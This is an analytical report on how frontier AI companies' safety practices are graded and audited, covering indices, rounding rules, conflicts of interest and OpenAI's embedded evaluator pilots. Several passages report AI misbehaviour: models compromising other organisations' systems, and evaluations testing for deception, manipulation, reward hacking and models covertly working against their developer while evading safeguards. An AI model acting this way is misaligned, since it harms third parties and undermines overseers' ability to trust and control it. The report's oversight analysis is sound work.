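Google endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for counting compute but won't publish the result. It explained that the number of operations, together with a model's size and other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and might help bad actors reverse-engineer the model. It also said that the industry has no standard way of reporting environmental figures.

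The worry about competitors has some merit, because a competitor that knew only the total could roughly guess the model's size and the number of training tokens. A total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations could mean a model of Llama's size or one twice as large that trained on half as many tokens, but developers know roughly which combinations work best. Meta's researchers ran small experiments, each using at most 10^22 operations, and extrapolated from them to find the best use of 3.8 × 10^25. The answer was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta chose.

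The guess would be much worse for many other models. Meta trained its smaller Llama models for far longer than this method recommends, because that made them better for their size. Mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning add more unknowns. A competitor would still learn how much its rival was willing to spend, which may be what developers most want to hide. Large competitors can probably estimate that already from chip purchases and data centres, which is harder for smaller companies and the public.

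The security argument seems weaker. A rounded count of operations seems unlikely to help anyone attack or copy a model. A detailed account of the architecture, data and training stages could, however, and Google's argument is mainly about the combined effect of several disclosures.

Compute disclosures could help regulators, journalists and customers see which models the laws should cover, judge claims that a model was unusually cheap, and tell whether a better model came from better methods or simply from more computing power. Wan and colleagues add that investors need cost figures to judge whether these models will pay for themselves. Even the largest companies can disclose compute. In 2024, Meta published the figure for a model that it considered comparable to GPT-4.

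A reasonable compromise is for developers to publish training compute to one significant figure, perhaps six months after release. They could say which activities the figure covers and how large the error might be without revealing the model's size or how much data it was trained on. That would be enough for all four points on the scale. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the figure, so the developer would also need a statement from an independent body that had seen the records, similar to what STREAM allows when test questions are too dangerous to publish.

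## Combining scores into a grade

A grader who has scored a company's tests, safety framework and compute figures separately still has to decide how much each score counts. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 uses 37 indicators to give each of nine companies six domain grades and one overall letter grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

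### From evidence to letters

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from company publications, news reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted it into a grading sheet for each domain and sent the sheets to seven reviewers, most of them academics, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The grading standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A.

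Each reviewer gave every company one letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. Each reviewer also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. It keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

The current harms domain combines benchmark results with privacy, past incidents and military work. The existential safety domain covers a company's plans and research for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The table shows the number of indicators in each domain in brackets.

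| Company | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
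| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

Because the domains count equally, an indicator in a small domain tends to matter more than one in a large domain. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator would make up 4.2% of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator only 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, and together they would make up 12.5% of the score, more than the three indicators on a company's internal tests for dangerous capabilities (8.3%). Few people would choose those weights deliberately. The reviewers may have corrected for this, but readers can't tell whether they did.

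### Rounding down

The institute uses the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus sign adds 0.3 and a minus sign subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+. It appears as a C in the results table but as a C+ in the text of the same report.

The institute doesn't state its rounding rule, but it calls the values on the scale "grade boundaries", so a company probably gets the highest letter whose value it has reached. This inference fits all nine overall grades in the table and all eight in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition. Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised six of the nine grades in the table.

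The domain grades seem to follow the same rule. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55:

*(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55*

That is below its published score of 2.66. The same calculation gives a figure below the published score for every company in both editions, which is consistent with the institute having rounded the domain scores down. Rounding to the nearest letter can't explain Meta's overall score of 1.32, because its six letters would then allow at most 1.26.

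Rounding down is legitimate, but it makes small differences look large. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter edition and got a C+. It then lost 0.03 points and dropped to a C, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and kept its C. A single reviewer could have changed OpenAI's grade by scoring it a full letter higher in one domain. Even if all seven reviewers graded that domain, this would have added about 0.024 to OpenAI's overall score, probably enough for a C+.

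The letters can also mislead readers about the order of the companies. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, yet its overall score is 0.01 points lower. Z.ai must have scored higher in some of the domains where they share a letter. The institute also says OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where the top three companies all have a C+. The institute could make these differences visible by publishing domain scores to two decimal places, as it does for overall scores.

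### The grades without existential safety

The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential safety, which makes it the most contested domain to include. It also has the lowest grades. Six companies got an F, and the reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and had earned their grades mainly through research and support for outside researchers.

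Anyone who thinks existential safety shouldn't count can estimate the overall grades without it, assuming that the institute rounds scores down to the nearest grade. Anthropic's six domain scores add up to 15.96 (six times 2.66). Its D+ in existential safety means a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. Subtracting this leaves 14.26 to 14.66 for the other five domains, an average of 2.85 to 2.93, which is a B-.

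| Company | Published grade | Rounded to the nearest letter | Score without existential safety | Grade without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 2.85–2.93 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 2.40–2.48 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.15–2.21 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.44–1.58 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | 0.92–1.06 | D- or D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | 0.90–1.04 | D- or D |
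| xAI | F | D- | 0.64–0.78 | F or D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.42–0.56 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.26–0.40 | F |

Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would certainly get better grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI might too, and all three would if every reviewer gave them a plain F in that domain, which counts as zero. The ranking would hardly change, because only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could swap places. The domain therefore mostly lowers everyone's grade. That is reasonable if the grade is meant to show whether a company is ready for much more powerful AI, but it is too harsh for a reader who only wants to know how the company handles today's models.

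### Discretion and fixed weights

Letting reviewers choose their own weights has the advantage that they can count a serious safety incident more heavily. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Safety incidents are one of nine indicators in that domain, so a formula with equal weights might have let decent benchmark scores make up for them unless it included a special rule.

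The disadvantage is that reviewers may apply a standard to one company and forget it for the next. In 2026, the index added an indicator on military use. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral seek defence partnerships. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. They also credited Anthropic for its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it's unclear whether the indicator lowered its grade, or by how much.

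The alternative is to fix the weights in advance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) does this to score how complete a model's documentation is.

| Section | Weight | Some of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Deception, hallucinations and jailbreaks (4% each); red-teaming results (1%) |
| Critical risk | 20% | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (5%); cyber risk (5%); child safety (4%) |
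| Model data | 15% | Training dataset (7%); data processing (6%) |
| Model details | 15% | Architecture (4%); name of the developing organisation (1%) |
| Intended use | 10% | Main uses (5%); uses to avoid (3%) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Inputs, outputs and token count (2% each) |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware (2%); energy use (1%) |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | A single item |

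These weights are public, so a reader who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate the score, which is impossible with the AI Safety Index. Red-teaming results count for no more than the name of the model's developer, and a description of the training data counts for more than the evidence on biological weapons. The amount of computing power used in training isn't an item.

Fixed weights can also influence which gaps look most serious. Mamirov and colleagues report that the 50 models they scored lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points per model, so the models could lose up to 200 points on each. Red-teaming results are worth one point per model, so the total lost could not exceed 50 even if no developer had published any. The share of available points lost is a better measure. It is 74% for deception,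 62% for hallucinations and 58% for child safety.

Reweighting the domains in the AI Safety Index is unlikely to change the order of the top four much, because OpenAI's letters are at least as good as Google DeepMind's in every domain, and Google DeepMind's are better than Meta's in every domain. Z.ai has a better grade than Meta on current harms, but for Z.ai to overtake Meta overall, the weight of that domain would have to rise from 17% to roughly 38–49%, with the other five sharing the rest equally. The weights affect a company's overall letter more than its rank, as the calculation without existential safety showed.

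### Automated scoring

Mamirov and colleagues also automated the scoring. For each item, their software searches the web for a model's documentation and gives the results to three language models, which each label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The software then uses the majority label. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. At that price a grader could update the scores every week, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index team needed a year to produce one edition.

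They say they validated the system on many types of model, but they report no comparison with scores given by people, so its accuracy is unknown. A majority vote helps only if the three language models make different mistakes. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when their errors are identical. Some shared errors are likely, since all three read the same search results and would all lack any document missing from them.

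xAI's results give some reason for concern. It scored about 80% in the Atlas, among the best companies, but only 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Part of the difference may be real, because the index scored Grok 3, and xAI has since published a model report for Grok 4.1 that covers some of the Atlas's heavily weighted subjects, such as training data and dual-use risk (the danger that useful abilities also help attackers). The index also covers much that the Atlas leaves out. Still, a gap this large is reason to check the scores by hand, and having people score a few hundred items would be enough for a useful estimate of the error rate.

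Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could focus its disclosures on the heavily weighted items. They reply that vague statements score lower than detailed ones, and that comparisons with other companies or over time would make selective disclosure obvious. The first reply is weaker, because a language model might well rate a long passage as informative when it isn't.

### Do different graders agree?

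Unlike the transparency index, the AI Safety Index gives no figure for how often its graders agreed. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. The comments show that the reviewers sometimes disagreed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for example, some found too little to evaluate, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

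Confidentiality probably lets reviewers be blunter about companies they may want to work with. The institute could keep it and still publish the highest and lowest grade for each domain, which would also help readers compare grades over time. Two reviewers left the panel after the winter edition and one joined. If the new reviewer grades more strictly than the two who left, grades would fall even if the companies had changed nothing.

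Another test is whether two separate schemes rank the same companies in the same order. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 transparency index in the same month as the winter 2025 AI Safety Index, and seven companies appear in both.

| Company | Transparency index: score | Rank among the seven | AI Safety Index, winter 2025: score | Rank among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 |
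| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.08 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.31 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 1.02 | 6 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.10 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.98 | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | 1.17 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the two schemes is 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only seven companies, two unrelated rankings would agree this well about one time in 20. Both schemes put the same three companies at the top. Most of the disagreement comes from xAI, and without it the correlation rises to 0.89. xAI had answered the safety institute's survey and published a safety framework, which helped it in the AI Safety Index, but it sent no report to the transparency team. A small change in scores could also have moved xAI from fourth place in the index, since the four companies from xAI to Alibaba were within 0.19 points of each other.

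The two schemes' agreement at the top is mildly reassuring, but they partly rely on the same documents and give credit for some of the same things, such as publishing the instructions a company gives its chatbot. They could therefore agree and both be wrong about how safe the companies are.

### The experience with company ratings

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six prominent agencies. It attributes 56% of their disagreement to measurement (how an agency assesses a given subject), 38% to scope (which subjects it covers) and only 6% to weight (how much each subject counts).

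If differences in measurement also cause most of the disagreement between AI grades, graders should spend more time on how they measure each indicator than on how they weight it. Whether they do is unknown, because seven companies are too few to repeat the analysis. Whistleblowing shows how measurement can change a grade. The transparency index gives a point even to a company that admits it has no policy, while the AI Safety Index grades the quality of the policy and whether the company has retaliated against staff. A company with no policy could therefore get full marks on whistleblowing from the first index and an F from the second.

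Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores on specific subjects. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index could easily have the same problem, because they know which company they are grading and may grade it in several domains. Anthropic has or shares the best letter grade in all six domains. This could be because Anthropic is better, or partly because reviewers who admire its safety research grade its governance more generously. Having different people grade each domain would reduce the effect. Hiding the company's name would reduce it more, but any expert would recognise the documents.

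People can eventually check credit ratings against which borrowers failed to repay. In a later summary of the study, Berg (2025) points out that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome like this, so the disagreement will persist. AI safety grades have the same problem, and incidents are a poor substitute. The two companies with the highest scores, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed their models' break-ins in the same month that the institute published its index. That might mean that the grades are wrong, that companies with more capable models have more serious incidents, or that companies which score well are more likely to admit them.

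Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every ESG rater use the same method, because it would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They also find that the ratings contain useful information despite the noise. The same advice seems right for AI. Readers should look at several indexes, trust them more where they agree, and check the evidence where they disagree widely, as they do over xAI.

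### Is the index unfair to open models?

Mistral, which came last, objects that the institute designed its criteria for closed models. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that the company says the ranking penalises open-weight models, whose users decide how to adjust and deploy them and can build the safety controls their situation requires.

The objection is partly valid for some indicators. One covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. Watermarking is also harder to enforce on a copy someone else runs. The three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and as NDTV notes, they also ranked in the bottom half.

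But all three scored higher than Mistral, and most of the 37 indicators have little to do with how a company releases its models. A company with open models can still publish a safety framework, pay outsiders to test a model before release and protect whistleblowers. Mistral hasn't published a framework. It says it complies with the EU's AI Act, which counts in its favour but doesn't show whether it does these things. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the company can't withdraw it afterwards.

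The objection could also have only a limited effect on the results. The indicators that fit open models worst are under current harms, where Mistral got an F. If the reviewers had given it a C there, its overall score would have risen to at most 0.66, which is still an F, though Mistral might have moved from ninth place to seventh. A fair compromise would be to mark the few unsuitable indicators as not applicable and grade open-model companies on the rest, with extra attention to what they do before release.

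### Points for cooperating, and for an opinion

The ten information-sharing indicators include two unusual ones, which record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

Survey answers contain facts that companies hadn't published, which is a reason to reward them. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to give details of their whistleblowing arrangements. But those facts can already improve a company's grade in the domains they concern, so a separate indicator for answering rewards the same cooperation twice. The five companies that answered are also the top five in the ranking, though, as with the transparency index, companies that cooperate may simply be more careful in general.

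The indicator on superintelligence is harder to defend, because whether a company supports the ban doesn't determine how well it tests its models. The institute's best reply is probably that a company's public position shows how seriously it takes the danger, and that people should be able to find out which companies support a ban, though they could learn this just as well from a note beside the grade.

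Neither indicator has much weight. If a reviewer counted all ten indicators equally, going from the worst to the best possible mark on one would raise the overall score by about 0.07 points. But that is more than the 0.04 points that separated Anthropic from a B-, the 0.02 that separated OpenAI from a C+, or the 0.01 that put Z.ai, which answered the survey, ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

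### One letter for six domains

Anthropic's C+ is an average of grades that run from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety. A customer worried about privacy and a legislator worried about loss of control would both do better to ignore the average and read the domain grades. Averaging also lets a company offset weakness in one domain with strength in another, even where the strength doesn't reduce the danger. For example, publishing the instructions a chatbot follows is useful, but it doesn't make up for having no plan to control a more powerful model.

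A stricter scheme could use each company's worst domain grade as its overall grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. This would stop high grades in some domains from offsetting low ones in others, but it would also give the same grade to Meta, which published a safety framework and had outsiders test its models, and Mistral, which got an F in five domains. Companies near the bottom would have little reason to improve anything except their worst domain.

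The main argument for an overall letter grade is that people will use it. Few readers will remember 54 domain grades, and a company's managers probably care more about a headline than about one cell in a table. The institute also prints the domain grades directly under the overall ones, so readers can still check them.

The average also mixes openness with conduct. Almost every company scored higher in the information sharing domain than overall, so its openness raised its safety grade. Without that domain, Google DeepMind would drop from a C to a C-, with a score between 1.81 and 1.87. An index could instead give two overall grades, one for what a company discloses and one for what it does.

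## Who grades, who pays them and what they can check

University researchers produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index and also campaigns against the development of superintelligence. SaferAI graded 12 safety frameworks, including one it had helped write. Readers need to know what a grader could gain from giving a high or low grade and how much it could check, although having something to gain doesn't make its grades wrong.

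Evaluation organisations, private auditors and governments could also grade disclosures, and so could a commercial rating agency if someone founded one.

| Grader | Expertise | Access | Income | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team | Research methods | Public documents and what developers volunteer | Grants and university funds | Members may want jobs or research money from the companies |
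| Campaigning nonprofit | Policy, with outside experts as reviewers | The same, plus surveys | Donations | Low grades help its campaign |
| Evaluation organisation, such as METR | Testing models | Models and some internal records, by agreement | Mostly donations, some fees | It needs the developer to let it back in |
| Private auditor | Checking records and procedures | Records and staff, by contract | Fees from the developer | It could lose the client |
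| Rating agency | It would have to hire experts | Public documents and whatever clients show it | Fees from rated companies or from readers | It could lose whoever pays |
| Government body | Varies, strong at a few institutes | Legal powers or agreements | Taxes | Governments also buy AI and want their own industry to succeed |

A university team can face a conflict of interest when a member takes a job at a company the team grades. For example, one member of the transparency index's 2025 team joined Google after the team had finished scoring the company. Nothing suggests that this affected Google's score, but whether there was a conflict depends on when the job talks began and whether that person scored Google. A university team could address this with little effort by publishing both facts and barring anyone who is discussing a job with a company from scoring it.

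A campaigning nonprofit is more likely to be too harsh, and an auditor that depends on fees is more likely to be too lenient. If both criticise the same disclosure, that is stronger evidence of a flaw than criticism from two campaigning nonprofits.

Governments can get information that nobody else can. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation may be exaggerated, but a court can order a company to hand over its records. A university team has no such power, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, which reviews the policies of seven major companies, notes that a company can restrict the accounts researchers use to access its models.

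A company's own staff have the best access. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) acknowledges that this access can make self-assessment thorough, but ranks self-assessment lowest for independence. It ranks checks by a credible outsider who is "reasonably disinterested" in the result one step higher. Most proposals for outside scrutiny try to give independent people some of the access that staff have.

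### If the rated company pays

Letter grades can be compared to the credit ratings that agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's give borrowers. Investors originally paid for these ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. This let everyone see the ratings for free, but it also let borrowers choose who rated them.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage-backed securities that later lost much of their value. Fees were one cause, because a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could take its business to another. The agencies' models also underestimated how widely house prices could fall.

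An agency that rated AI developers would probably be under more pressure to please its clients than one that rates ordinary companies' debt. A large credit agency has thousands of clients, so it can lose one with little effect on its income. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and an agency that charged each of them the same fee would lose 11% of its income if one left. Rating mortgage securities is the closer comparison, because a few banks arranged a large share of the deals.

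Readers such as investors and insurers could pay instead. They might buy detailed reports on developers, as investors buy ESG ratings, and the agency could publish the headline grades. The agency would then have less reason to please developers, but they might no longer see a benefit in showing it confidential records. It might also concentrate on risks to investors' money, such as lawsuits, and neglect harms to everyone else.

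*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several safeguards for auditors that would also suit a rating agency. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

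*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends nonprofit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder could put an auditor out of business by withdrawing. A stronger version would have every developer pay into a common fund, whose managers would assign each developer a grader for several years. A developer could still lobby to shrink the fund, but it couldn't punish a grader for a harsh grade by cancelling a contract.

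Many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* would benefit from a market for audits. Their employers include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which all test or certify technology, and that work is also why they know the subject.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with continuing access who works inside a developer, like a resident inspector at a nuclear plant. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

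Within days, on September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published an open letter on what such arrangements would need. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions, and its signatories include Stuart Russell, who also grades companies for the AI Safety Index, and Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's director. On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

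| The letter's condition | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep editorial control. No developer owns them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on the findings | OpenAI owns none of the four, but it reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| Several organisations take part and can disagree in public | Four take part, each with its own subject |
| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. Redactions are time-limited and only protect things like security and customers' data | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
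| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | The pilots are short, and OpenAI need not renew them |
| Access matches that of senior staff doing similar work, with private conversations | Evaluators see selected models and records, and OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview |

The details in the right-hand column come from Mother Jones and from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the companies' announcements at length. Both conclude that OpenAI hasn't given the access Altman promised. Thezvi adds that no law forced OpenAI to do any of this and that the four groups are good choices.

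The pilots at least allow much more time. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days. But it will examine a narrower subject, namely whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

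METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can choose its own priorities within it. OpenAI admits that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) among the behaviours those tests should capture.

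Goodfire's project is the hardest to call an independent assessment. Its researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can fix problems. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but thezvi thinks the project looks much like contract work.

None of the four pilots will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out. This is the biggest gap for grading, because many of the promises in OpenAI's safety framework would stay unverified even if all four went perfectly.

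#### Who decides what the public reads

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations is more troubling, because Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

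Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team repeated a safety test until the model passed and that nobody kept the earlier results. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but perhaps not what. Graders could still use such refusals, for example by not awarding the point for outside review to any risk report that depends on an unconfirmed claim.

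Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a test was badly designed, where early publication would harm only the company's reputation.

*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, a column in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, suggests letting an independent security expert decide what to leave out when publication could be dangerous. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reason for each redaction and any serious disagreement with the company. This would be better than leaving the decision to the developer, which has an interest in secrecy, or to the evaluator, which may not realise what an attacker could use.

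#### The dismissals

Auditors learn a lot from talking to staff, but OpenAI's staff may now be more careful about what they say. In early October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property.

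OpenAI disputes this. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their public letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company wasn't more specific.

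Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule on confidential information or punished the researchers for helping an auditor. An employee who reads both accounts still can't tell how much is safe to share with Apollo, so the safest choice is to share little. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rule that the three broke, with examples of what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

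### Are the evaluators independent?

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, nine months before its letter. It sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. It forbids the company that provides the AI system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes and other jobs held at the same time. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have started using it.

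Transluce is well placed to promote the standard because, according to its *Governance* page, it founded and chairs the forum. It is also one of OpenAI's four evaluators. Practitioners often write an industry's first standards because few other people know enough to do it, but they tend to write standards they can meet.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman attacked this arrangement in two blog posts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members have too many ties to the companies they evaluate. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, a group that works on AI standards, previously advised OpenAI and directed an AI programme at a charity that funds such work. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

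METR is the best-known organisation in this network. It has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Bak-Coleman objects to a less direct influence, from donors whose wealth partly depends on AI companies. He judges it by METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

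Bak-Coleman compares the evaluators to a "Cleaner Futures" institute with money from a charity linked to BP and Shell. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because many of the donors give money out of fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so their influence might make an evaluator harsher. But a donor could fear AI in general and still trust one company, perhaps one in which the donor has shares. Bak-Coleman is right that neither good intentions nor a nonprofit between the donor and the evaluator would reassure a sceptical public.

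#### The gaps in AEF-1

People involved in the forum responded to the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which he criticised in December. His most convincing objection, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is to a checklist question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

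One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company, and METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR also credited someone who had recently left OpenAI in a report evaluating OpenAI. A Transluce report on GPT-4o has a co-author who had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the model's system card.

In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures. METR deserves credit for telling readers about the job talks even though the checklist didn't require it. Its disclosure also shows that AEF-1 could easily be improved by adding a question about recent jobs and current job talks.

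AEF-1 also forbids control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this but would still allow it to do the assessment. Two American heart associations are stricter about such ties when they write medical guidelines. They let a panel member with ties to a competing product join the discussion, but not vote on the affected recommendations.

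This is a useful model for AI, where banning everyone who has worked in the industry would exclude many of the people who understand it. Someone who had left OpenAI within the past four years could explain its systems to the other graders but not score the company. This would be easy for the AI Safety Index, which has seven reviewers, because the institute could average the other six scores.

Some of Bak-Coleman's other objections are harder to meet. No checklist can stop an evaluator from hoping that a developer will invite it back. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the same complaint more bluntly, calling evaluators subordinates who depend on developers for access to their models. Only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would solve this, and for now that would have to come from a law or a long contract. Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for allowing donors to have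 undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could fix that by adding one question.

The forum doesn't seem to have published a reply to either post. Its letter of September 18 had already addressed some of the criticism by requiring evaluators to mitigate conflicts as well as disclose them, and to have funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. OpenAI's rules for its pilots also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Nobody has yet tested whether these rules work when an evaluator finds something seriously embarrassing.

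### What access adds to a grade

A grader without access can catch contradictions but not a consistent falsehood. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz observes that after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had compromised other organisations' systems, nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what had happened.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. The middle column below summarises their definitions. The right-hand column is an inference about what a competent auditor at each level could detect if it looked in the right place.

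| Level | What the auditor does | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | A misreported score, or a test on a different version from the one released |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines risks across the company | Bad results left out of a report, an untested internal model or a broken promise in a safety framework |
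| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers more of its systems and processes | Records that the company selected to mislead the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously and can rule out significant deception | Forged records, or a change made after the auditor's visit |

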